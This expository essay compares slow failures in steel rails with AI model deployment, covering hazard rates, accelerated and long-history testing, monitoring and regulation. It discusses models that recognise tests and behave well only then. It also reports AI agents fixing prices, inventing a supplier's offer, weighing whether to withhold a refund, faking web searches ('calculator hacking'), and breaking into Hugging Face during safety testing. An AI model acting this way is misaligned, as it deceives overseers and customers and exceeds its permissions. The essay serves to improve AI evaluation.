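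All three explanations fit the fixed-weights argument, but they undermine the idea that thorough testing before release is enough. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without a new evaluation or release, the firm could no longer tell whether the agent had changed by as much as it did around its largest release. The estimate ranges from 1 to 21 weeks because it depends on 14 batches and a few sudden steps.

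### Tests that a model can recognise

A model may also behave differently when the input looks like a test. Invented company names, unusually tidy files or an implausible emergency could reveal that it is one. This is consistent with the fixed-weights argument, because the clues are part of the input. A test can therefore miss a failure even if it covers the right subject and runs for a long time.

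Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary sessions, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well whenever it recognises one. Testers would see misbehaviour in only 0.1% of their sessions. If they ran ten times as many, they would measure that 0.1% more precisely, but it would still be a tenth of the real rate. If the model recognised every test, they would never see the failure. Longer test sessions might make recognition more likely by giving the model more clues.

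Testers would instead have to make their tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use. OpenAI's simulation of deployment on its internal coding traffic is a step in this direction. To check directly whether a model recognises tests, testers could give it the same real tasks twice, once unchanged and once with obvious signs of a test, and compare its behaviour. A difference would show that those signs affected its behaviour. If there were no difference, the model might still have recognised both versions as tests from clues the testers had overlooked.

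## Can a short test stand in for long service?

Both sides of the debate over AI testing accept that a model's weights stay fixed and that its replies depend on what it has read. They first disagree over whether a few days of testing can show what months of use would do. The answer depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance that a system still working now will fail in the next hour. If that rate stays the same however long the system has been running, many short tests can replace a long one. If it rises with use, every short test may pass even though most systems will eventually fail.

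### Two kinds of rail with the same 20-year record

Suppose the share of rails that have failed after t years is

F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/20)^b)

Engineers call this a Weibull distribution and often use it for the lifetimes of parts. The hazard rate falls with age if b is below 1, stays constant if b is 1 and rises if b is above 1. By year 20 the formula gives 63% for any b. Before then, the results for 1,000 rails differ greatly:

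| Years in the track | Failures so far, constant hazard (b = 1) | Failures so far, rising hazard (b = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 95 | 1 |
| 5 | 221 | 16 |
| 10 | 393 | 118 |
| 20 | 632 | 632 |

A one-year trial would give the mill plenty of warning if the hazard were constant. With b = 3, the mill would have only a 12% chance of seeing any failure, so every rail would probably survive the trial, even though 632 of them will later break.

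Testing more rails does not help much. Testing 2,000 rails would double the expected failures to 0.25, whereas testing the original 1,000 for a second year would multiply them by eight. The mill would need to test about 390,000 rails to see 49 failures in the first year.

b = 3 is only an illustration. New York's rail breakages in early 1907 were mostly in new rails and don't show such a steep rise.

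### What a clean result rules out

A system can pass a test without failing and still have a nonzero failure rate. The earlier rule that a tester needs about 3/p sessions to catch a failure also gives an upper limit on that rate. After n independent trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is at most about 3/n, which approximates the p at which (1 − p)^n equals 5%. For 1,000 trials, the limit is about 0.3%.

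The limit applies only to the conditions tested, including the length of the test. After a first year without failures, with b = 3, the mill could correctly put the failure rate for that year below 0.3%. If it assumed the same rate for the next 19 years, it would expect at most 6% of the rails to fail by year 20, but 63% would.

The trials also have to be independent. A thousand replies to the same ten prompts reveal little about an eleventh prompt. If graders miss half the failures, the limit doubles to 0.6%.

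Even a very large test can miss very rare failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) give the example of a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A test of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the bias. But testers would need to know which conversations are risky, and past conversations may not trigger a danger that comes with a new feature.

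### An hour in boiling water

Testers who know the cause of a slow failure can sometimes speed it up. By the diffusion formula given earlier, raising the temperature of steel from T₁ to T₂ speeds up the nitrogen atoms in it by a factor of

exp[(Q/R)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

With Q at about 77 kJ per mole, nitrogen moves about 870 times as fast at 100°C (373 kelvin) as at 20°C (293 kelvin). One hour at 100°C therefore matches 870 hours, or about five weeks, at 20°C. Instead of leaving a bent piece of rail in a warm room for a month before the drop test, a mill could have kept it in boiling water for an hour. Eight days in the water would have matched about twenty years in the track, counting only the movement of nitrogen.

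More heat would save more time, but it can also start a process that hardly occurs in cold steel. Knight (1973), in *Susceptibility of Temper Embrittled Materials to Strain-Ageing*, stretched specimens of two alloy steels by 2.5%, left them at room temperature for 14 months, then held some at 100°C and others at 205°C for two hours. In the steel that aged most, the 14 months had added about 6,000 pounds per square inch to the stress needed to make it yield. Treatment at 100°C added nothing more, but treatment at 205°C brought the total rise to nearly 20,000. Knight attributed the jump to carbon, which affects ageing at 205°C but not at 100°C or below. Aluminium in the steel had largely prevented ageing by nitrogen.

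For nitrogen, the formula equates two hours at 205°C with about 46 years at 20°C. An engineer who applied it to Knight's hotter test would have predicted a large change, caused by carbon, that cold steel might never undergo. The test at 100°C did not have this problem, but it added the equivalent of only ten weeks to the 14 months, so it could not show much either.

Using the wrong value of Q also gives the wrong answer: with the 84 kJ per mole that Wert found for carbon, the hour in boiling water would match ten weeks instead of five. Heat can even weaken the process under test, because warm iron can hold more nitrogen in solution, so less separates as nitride.

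Above all, an accelerated test has to speed up the process that will cause the failure. Boiling water would not have made a transverse fissure grow, and the repeated blows that produced fissures would not have revealed nitrogen's effect over several weeks. A mill in 1910 that did not know whether fissures or nitrogen would break its rails could have run the wrong test and passed rails that would later break.

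### Whether agents become riskier as they work

METR measures an AI agent's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes half the time. Success falls as tasks get longer, so its graph looks like a survival curve. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed explaining the curve by a constant hazard, meaning that the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, as measured in human working time. The time horizon would then be the agent's half-life, and the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long.

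By February 2026, Ord had abandoned this idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another analysis had found values of b around 0.6 for AI agents, which Ord took to mean that their hazard falls as they work. Short tests would then catch more of the failures, because more would happen early. With b = 0.6 in the rail example, 153 of the 1,000 rails would fail in the first year.

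Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such a curve cannot show whether the hazard falls during a task, because tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose agents attempt equal numbers of hard and easy tasks, and every hour they fail on 50% of the hard tasks still running and 5% of the easy ones. In the first hour, 27.5% of all runs fail. By the eleventh hour, almost all the remaining runs are on easy tasks, so the overall hazard has fallen to about 5%, even though the hazard for each run has stayed the same.

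Repeated runs of the same task can separate the two effects because they show how much tasks differ. Zhao analysed METR's records this way and found signs of a rising hazard for all five leading models in an older dataset, and for three of the five he could analyse in a newer one. But this interpretation depends on the first hour of a long task being no harder than a task that takes an hour in total.

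Zhao tested that assumption with chains of arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 problems eight times with 24 steps and eight times with 48. The first 24 steps were identical in both versions, and the model got all of them right in 697 of 800 short runs but only 573 of 800 long ones. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, took the same test with 48 and 96 steps, and its success rate on the shared steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in the long runs.

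The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop for the first model and about half of it for the second. A short task may therefore poorly predict even the start of a long one. A one-hour test that gives an agent one hour's worth of files may underestimate the failures in the first hour of a week-long job that starts with many more files.

The second half of a long run was riskier than the first. In the first experiment with Qwen3-8B, the rate of getting all 48 steps right was 49.5 percentage points below the lowest rate consistent with two equally risky halves. In a later experiment, Zhao supplied the correct result of step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task. The error rate fell back to that of a short task. Restarting removed both the model's earlier work and half of the lists, so the experiment does not show which caused the extra errors. The models were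 also small and used no tools, so the size of the effect may be very different for agents doing real work.

### Ten thousand short sessions and one long run

Suppose the chance that an agent has failed by hour t of a run is 1 − exp(−(t/10,000)^b), and that each new session starts with an empty history. A tester could run 10,000 one-hour sessions or a single run of 10,000 hours:

| Hazard within a run | Expected failures in 10,000 one-hour sessions | Chance that one 10,000-hour run fails |
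|---|---|---|
| Falling (b = 0.6) | 40 | 63% |
| Constant (b = 1) | 1 | 63% |
| Rising (b = 3) | 0.00000001 | 63% |

If the hazard is constant, the two tests are equally likely to reveal a failure. If it falls over time, the short sessions are more likely to reveal one, and they take only an hour if they all run at once. But if it rises with b = 3, the short sessions have one chance in 100 million of revealing a failure that the long run would probably show. Both tests total the same number of hours, but in the short sessions the agent never accumulates more than an hour of history.

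The long run, however, takes nearly 14 months and gives only one result. If it ends without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the chance of failure per run is below 95%. Five runs without a failure lower this limit to 45%, and 59 lower it to 5%. A tester who expects a rising hazard therefore needs many long histories and a way to produce them quickly.

### Three ways to save time

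Most of a long deployment consists of waiting for people, deliveries or the next working day. Testers can leave out the waiting, or start with a history that already exists:

| Method | How it saves time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Long simulated run | Simulated customers and suppliers answer at once | Few runs, and the customers may not behave like people |
| Preloaded history | The test begins with an old conversation or a full memory | Another model may have helped to create the history |
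| Compressed calendar | Sessions meant to be days or weeks apart run back to back | The timeline contains only the changes its designers thought of |

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test, built by the company Andon Labs, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a simulated year. The history grows to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The agent makes all the decisions, so its early mistakes affect what it faces later. But the headline score averages only five runs.

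In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Lukas Petersson (2026), a co-founder of Andon Labs, described unprompted conduct in these simulations. Examples included competing agents that fixed prices together and an agent that invented a rival supplier's offer. Anthropic's Fable considered withholding a refund because the customer was simulated and could not be harmed. It is hard to infer from such a run how the model would treat real customers.

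Faster simulations may leave out the conditions that cause slow failures. The bank Nubank runs batches of 100 simulated customer-service conversations in under ten minutes, according to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026). The batches have caught faulty tool calls before they reached customers. But Nubank replaces any tool that changes records with a stand-in, so the batches do not test persistent state or side effects. Running more of them would not reveal a problem that builds up in customers' records.

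#### Starting with a full memory

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, tested AI office assistants at successive points in a long history of routine tasks. They filled an assistant's memory with the first part of that history, gave it a fixed set of 40 requests without letting it save anything new, then repeated the test with 200 more tasks in memory. They also ran each request without any memory. They counted a violation only if the assistant answered unsafely with the memory but not without it, and they could trace the unsafe answer to the memory.

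The researchers needed this comparison because the work itself can change. On a real mailbox from the energy company Enron, violations accumulated even for an assistant without a memory, as emails became more numerous and more sensitive before the company's collapse. Without the comparison, the researchers could have mistaken a change in the emails for an effect of memory, just as an engineer could mistake the effect of heavier trains for aging in the rails.

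Violations generally rose as the memory grew, even when the requests stayed the same. In two invented offices, some memory systems that searched widely through the past reached violation rates of 30% to 50%, while one that favoured recent items often stayed between 10% and 20%. The stress tests used requests that had already caused a violation in a pilot run, so these rates are not estimates of how often real users would meet the problem.

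Shuffling the past tasks left the upward trend largely intact, but greatly reduced the effect in one design that arranges memories as a tree. So for most of these designs, the content of the history mattered more than its order. This supports preloading, because a tester can quickly assemble a long history without reproducing the exact sequence of events.

#### Fifty sessions without the wait

In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) ran agents through generated timelines of 50 to 200 back-to-back sessions. The agents had to remember facts such as budgets and project decisions, some of which changed along the way. Accuracy generally fell over the sessions, although the weights stayed the same.

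The memory systems failed in different ways. With GPT-4o mini, a system that repeatedly rewrote its notes had lost 88% of the facts by session 50, but it gave outdated values for only 19% of the facts that had changed. Another system, MemoryOS, lost none of the facts but gave outdated values for 87% of the changed ones. A timeline in which nothing changed would have missed this fault in MemoryOS, even over 1,000 sessions.

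Agents also did worse when a task silently depended on a fact, such as writing an email to "my gym", than when they were asked for the fact directly. And compressing the calendar doesn't speed up everything that happens between sessions. A simulated user doesn't gradually lose a skill or come to trust the assistant more unless the designers write that into the script. As with the rails, they have to know what might cause the failure before they can accelerate it.

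### Checks against real use

The best check of a preloaded test is the OpenAI study by Williams and colleagues. They took conversations that ChatGPT users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message and had a newer model write the next reply. An automated grader looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After the newer model's release, they compared the predicted rates with those in real traffic. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

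Across three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would not change from the previous model. It also underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

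Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test software and the live product. Without those differences, using conversations from the older model would have made the predictions wrong by a factor of about 2.5 at most. This partly answers the objection that a replayed log contains another model's replies. However, the new model wrote only one reply in each conversation, so its own mistakes could not build up. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, but this result was preliminary and covered average rates, which could hide a rise in the longest conversations.

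Simulated users are less reliable than real histories. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 AI models play the customer in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The models were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. On a scale of 0 to 100 for resemblance to real users, the best model scored 76.0 and people scored 92.7. The people were paid to play a part, so even their sessions did not fully reproduce deployment.

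Andon Labs has taken its agents into real businesses and had installed seven vending machines by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025*. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* reports that agents could outperform humans in the simulation but did much worse in a real shop. Petersson told PYMNTS that this was mainly because human customers could talk to the agent, which led to situations the simulation had not included. But a single shop cannot show how often an agent would fail, and nobody can run hundreds of identical shops.

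Petersson's team therefore copies a real business with its accumulated history and continues it as a simulation. At one of the team's radio stations, a Gemini model had agreed to play a song associated with Nazi marches. The team put the same request to four models 25 times each in a copy of the station. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, so the original incident was probably not a fluke. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it, but their true rates for this request and this history could still be as high as about 11%. The trials give little evidence of how either model would behave after a different year on air.

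Predictions of how fast agents deteriorate have much weaker support. *Agent Drift* (2026) simulated 847 workflows and projected that drift would become detectable after a median of 73 interactions and then accelerate. The acceleration could come from the way the simulation works, and only records from deployed agents could show whether it happens in practice.

No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have checked whether failures increase with exposure at the same rate in a simulation and in deployment. OpenAI could start with the conversations it already has, by comparing predicted and actual rates separately for short and long histories.

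## Can monitoring in service catch what tests miss?

A short test matters less if a product shows warning signs before it does harm and somebody acts on them in time. Let w be the time between the first detectable sign and the harm, d the time it takes someone to notice the sign, and r the time needed to repair or withdraw the product. Monitoring prevents the harm only if

d + r < w

A fissure in a rail could grow for months or years, so w was often long. But for decades nobody could see inside the steel, so d was even longer. The developer of a hosted AI model, one that runs on the developer's own computers, can replace it within about a day, so r is short. Whether monitoring works depends mostly on how soon someone notices a problem.

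### Failure reports by heat and mill

When a rail failed, Davis wanted the section foreman to report the kind of failure, any defect on the broken faces, and the condition of the track and trains. The foreman also had to clean off any rust and copy the heat number and other marks from the rail. He had to do this at once because the track might soon change, though a laboratory could examine the steel later.

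A railway could use the heat number to look for other rails from the same few tons of steel, and the maker's name to compare mills. Davis considered comparing mills one of the most important uses of the statistics, since nearly every railway could choose between two or more.

The system had gaps, because foremen too often reported the wrong heat number and many railways did not insist on a report for every failed rail. Davis also had to reassure trackmen that sending in many reports would not reflect badly on their maintenance. If some foremen held reports back out of that fear, the districts that reported most honestly would have seemed to have the worst rails.

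### A five-year guarantee

By 1915 nearly all American makers replaced, free of charge, any rail that proved defective in its first five years. This gave railways a reason to find bad rails early, but the guarantee does little to reveal a defect that appears after 20 years.

In the earlier example of a rising hazard (b = 3), about 16 of every 1,000 rails fail within five years and 632 within 20. The guarantee would cover only 2.5% of the failures in those 20 years, so a mill could honour it cheaply even if most of its rails broke after it expired. If the hazard were constant, the guarantee would cover 35%.

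The dates of the accidents show the same limit. On these terms, cover for the Sharon rail would have ended four months before it broke, and cover for the Central Islip rails would have ended about 15 years before they broke. The Manchester rail was still within its first year, but cover would have provided only a free rail after a wreck that killed 29 people.

Railways could have had better warning from failure reports if they had counted failures by the age of the rail. Out of 100,000 rails with b = 3, about 12 would fail in the first year, 87 in the second, 237 in the third, 460 in the fourth and 754 in the fifth. The total is small, but an engineer could see from the steady rise that many more failures were likely. This works only if the cause is already acting on the rails, which was not true of the wartime traffic at Central Islip.

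### Detector cars

Track inspectors could see a split head or a broken base, but not a fissure still inside the head. Keevil (1959), in *Detector car history and new developments*, describes breaking rails as a serious and fast-growing menace to the railways before 1926 and identifies the transverse fissure as the source.

In 1923 the American inventor Elmer Sperry began working on a way to find fissures in rails. His detector car sent a heavy electric current through the rail and moved coils through the magnetic field the current produced. A crack forced the current to flow around it, which disturbed the field. Transportation History's *How Do You Inspect Miles of Railroad Track* (2018) dates the first commercial run in the United States to 15 November 1928, on the Wabash Railway between Ohio and Indiana. The car tested 155 miles of track in two weeks, about 11 miles a day. According to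 Railway Wonders of the World's *Remarkable Safety Apparatus that Discovers Invisible Flaws*, such a car moved at five to nine miles an hour while testing and occasionally dropped a splash of paint onto the track.

The run came 17 years after the Manchester wreck showed how dangerous fissures were. For most of that time, railways knew what to look for but had no instrument that could find it in the track.

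*Recent Progress in Rail Fissure Detection*, which looks back on the cars' first ten years of American service, gives a breakdown of the defects they found over five years:

| Defect | Share of those found |
|---|---|
| Transverse or compound fissures | 40% |
| Vertical split heads | 40% |
| Horizontal split heads | 15% |
| Other defects | 5% |

Many of these defects were invisible from outside, so the cars detected flaws that inspection by eye would miss. But the shares cover only the defects the cars detected. To judge how many the cars missed, a railway would have to count the rails that broke soon after a clean test.

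Rail joints seem to have been a weak spot. According to TCA, a site for model-train collectors, ultrasonic testing began in 1949 with a hand-held check at each joint. *Rail Defect Testing in the United States* (1969) presented a new ultrasonic system that could find most cracks in the joint area. By then, 25 Sperry cars were testing more than 130,000 miles of track a year.

How much a detector car helps depends on how often it returns. Suppose it tests a line once a year and finds 80% of detectable cracks on each pass. If cracks stay detectable for two years before the rail breaks, the car tests each one twice and misses only 4% (0.2²). If they stay detectable for six months, half will break the rail between visits, and the car will catch only 40%. These figures assume that each test is independent, but the car might miss a crack at an awkward angle every time.

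### Watching a deployed model

In a staged release, an AI developer gives a new version of a model to a small group first and extends it to everyone if nothing goes wrong. Problems in the first group can warn the developer before other users are affected. OpenAI did this on a small scale when it tried its April 2025 update to GPT-4o on some users before the full release.

For slow failures, the early group has to stay ahead of the others. Suppose it gets the model 60 days before everyone else, and a failure appears once a user has built up 90 days of saved notes. The early users will meet the failure on day 90 and the others on day 150, so the developer has 60 days to notice and respond. This works however long the failure takes to develop, as long as the developer can notice and respond in less time than the lead. If the early stage lasts only a week, the lead is also only a week.

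The early group also has to be large. By the 3/p rule, it needs about 30,000 long-term users to catch a failure that affects one in 10,000 of them. Those users must also stay on the same version. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, so an early group would have had about ten weeks with each version on average.

#### How often to look

Zara, the AI job interviewer that Zhang and Esposito studied, conducted roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week, and reviewers scored fewer than one in 250. Critical failures reached 6.3% of the reviewed samples before falling to 2.5%, so they were common enough for reviewers to find in a sample. But a fault that occurred in one interview in 10,000 would have affected several candidates a week, and even the largest batch of recordings would have had only about a 3% chance of including a case.

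Zhang and Esposito derive a rule for how often to evaluate. Let c be the cost of one round of evaluation, q the rate at which the agent's reliability drifts, and κ the cost to the firm of acting on an outdated estimate. If the firm evaluates every h weeks, its weekly cost from these two sources is about

c/h + κqh/2

The first term falls as h grows and the second rises. The total is lowest when

h = √(2c/κq)

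If an agent drifts four times as fast, the firm should evaluate it twice as often. This rule assumes that reliability drifts in many small steps, but most of the change in Zara came in a few jumps, so a firm would also need to check after every known change to the system. Zhang and Esposito add that evaluation has no value if the firm cannot fix the problems it finds.

Many businesses do not monitor their agents. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes an agent that staff without engineering training built in the legal department of a large aerospace company. When someone asked how the company would detect that the agent had stopped working correctly, and who would get the alert, no one could answer.

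Such an agent can get worse even if its users change nothing, because a supplier updates the model, a permission expires or a source of documents goes out of date. Levy and Berger propose that the agent's owner list everything it depends on, set minimum conditions for using it, and have software check those conditions on a schedule and after each change. Their prototype reached the expected verdict in all six cases. But they wrote both the cases and the expected verdicts, and the prototype depends on an AI model that could also change without notice.

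#### Harm that nobody reports

A broken rail is hard to overlook, but a user may not realise that a chatbot has harmed them. In Zhang and Esposito's model, the expected number of complaints in a week is

π × V × φ

where V is the number of sessions, φ the share that fail and π the chance that a user who meets a failure reports it. If φ doubles while π halves, complaints stay the same. Requests for help with Zara's interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to requests about technical problems, which fits the improvement that reviewers saw. It could also mean that candidates had become less likely to complain.

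For some slow failures, π may be close to zero. People who enjoy a flattering assistant have no reason to report it, and someone who has gradually lost a skill may not connect the loss with the tool. Complaints then give no warning, however many users the product has. Automated monitoring of conversations helps only if the developer has specified what to look for, just as the railways had to know about fissures before Sperry could build a car to find them.

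A useful report would record the AI equivalent of a heat number: the exact version of the model, not just the product's name, along with its standing instructions, the conversation, any saved notes and the tools it used.

### Legal duties and voluntary commitments

Some monitoring of AI systems is compulsory, but in early December 2026 the main American plan for outside audits is not:

| Measure | Status |
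|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk AI systems | Law, postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU incident reporting for the most powerful general-purpose models | Law, in force |
| California's incident reporting for frontier models | Law, in force |
| White House accord on audits and internal controls | Voluntary, with a first deadline of 31 December 2026 |

The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights, for instance by screening job applicants. The provider of a high-risk system must monitor it after putting it on the market and report serious incidents to the authorities. These are the duties closest to the railways' failure reports. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems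 and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products such as machinery.

California's SB 53 gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. A chatbot that slowly makes its users dependent would not normally qualify, so the law leaves out much of the slow harm that monitoring is supposed to catch.

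In September 2026 six companies signed an accord at the White House, committing to independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes it as a self-regulatory framework in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 3 December the government's AI task force and the companies set deadlines for four goals of the accord. A Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord nonbinding. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

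Hiring an auditor by a certain date leaves open what the auditor may see and how long the work continues. An auditor who can follow the same deployed model for months could compare its failure rates in short and long histories. This would reveal far more about slow failures than a yearly check of the company's procedures, in which the auditor might never read a long conversation.

Some evaluators want outside testing to start much earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote on X that release to the public is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a dangerous model could already do damage during training or internal tests. Axios, which reported the remark, also described a mid-2026 case in which OpenAI's models, during safety testing, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Monitoring that begins at release would have come too late to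 stop the break-in.

### A wait before the next model

A fault in one AI model can affect its successors, because developers increasingly use their latest model to help build the next. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger new model work on the next one.

The wait is part of a wider plan for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. Amodei opposes a general pause and presents the wait mainly as a way to keep self-improvement from getting out of control.

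The wait could also be a period of observation, four to six times as long as the two weeks METR had with some recent models. Embedded evaluators could use the time to run long tasks and follow staff who use the model for other work. If nobody did this, the wait would slow development but reveal few slow failures.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, no longer than METR's short evaluations. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the short wait to the pressure on AI companies to balance safety with investors' demands for new models. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait. The company also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, which helped it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is some evidence that extra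 time helps if people use it to look for problems, although these problems were in the company's systems, not the model's behaviour.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, objected that the plan amounts to "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to control. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that large labs can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models. A business that builds many small custom models would have to pay again for each one.

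The objection is strong against a law that treats every model alike. Amodei's proposal concerns frontier AI, so a law could exempt small models and avoid most of the cost. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, particularly those that people can download and strip of their safeguards. A law that exempts small models could therefore miss some of the models that are hardest to withdraw.

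Other critics think the wait would achieve too little. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the wait to the AI Futures Project's forecasting model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by only about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because research continued with the previous AI model, which was only slightly weaker. The exact numbers depend on speculative assumptions about how AI speeds up research, but the reason for the small effect does not. Continued use of the previous AI model also limits the wait as a safeguard, since a slow failure in that model could still affect the research.

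Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project goes further in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China, and would pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time for that agreement. In early December, VandeHei and Allen reported no new laws in the eleven weeks since Amodei first called for oversight.

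### Withdrawing a rail, a hosted model and published weights

Noticing a failure helps only if somebody can then remove the cause, and this differs greatly between rails and the two ways of supplying an AI model:

| Product | How many copies share a fault | Who can withdraw it | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | Perhaps one rail, or one heat | The railway, with a track crew | Other rails with the same fault |
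| Hosted model | Every copy of that version | The developer, within about a day | Saved notes, altered files and effects on users |
| Published weights | Every copy of that version | Each person who holds a copy | Any copy that its holder keeps |

A railway had to replace rails one at a time, but the rails did not all fail together, because they came from different heats, entered the track in different years and carried different loads. This gave the railway some protection, since it could treat the first breaks as a warning about the rest.

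All copies of a hosted model have the same weights. A fault that affects one user in a million each week would reach 500 people a week in a service with 500 million weekly users. Shared weights also make repair easier, because the developer can correct every copy at once. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, but no railway could have done it with all its track.

Restoring old weights does not undo what the faulty version has already done. An agent may have saved misleading notes, damaged a document or published something that others have copied. If the restored version reads those notes, the failure can continue. A developer therefore needs dated copies of the agent's memory and files as well as its weights. But restoring these copies cannot reverse the effect of months of flattery on a user.

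Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall them. It can issue a warning and a corrected version, but people who have downloaded the old version may never hear about the problem, or may prefer to keep what they have. They may also have altered the model, so the developer's test results no longer apply to it. Because the model runs on their own computers, the developer does not see most of its failures.

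Developers therefore have to rely more on a clean test before release when people can download the model. They could reduce the risk by first offering the model as a hosted service for several months, while they can still monitor its use and withdraw it.
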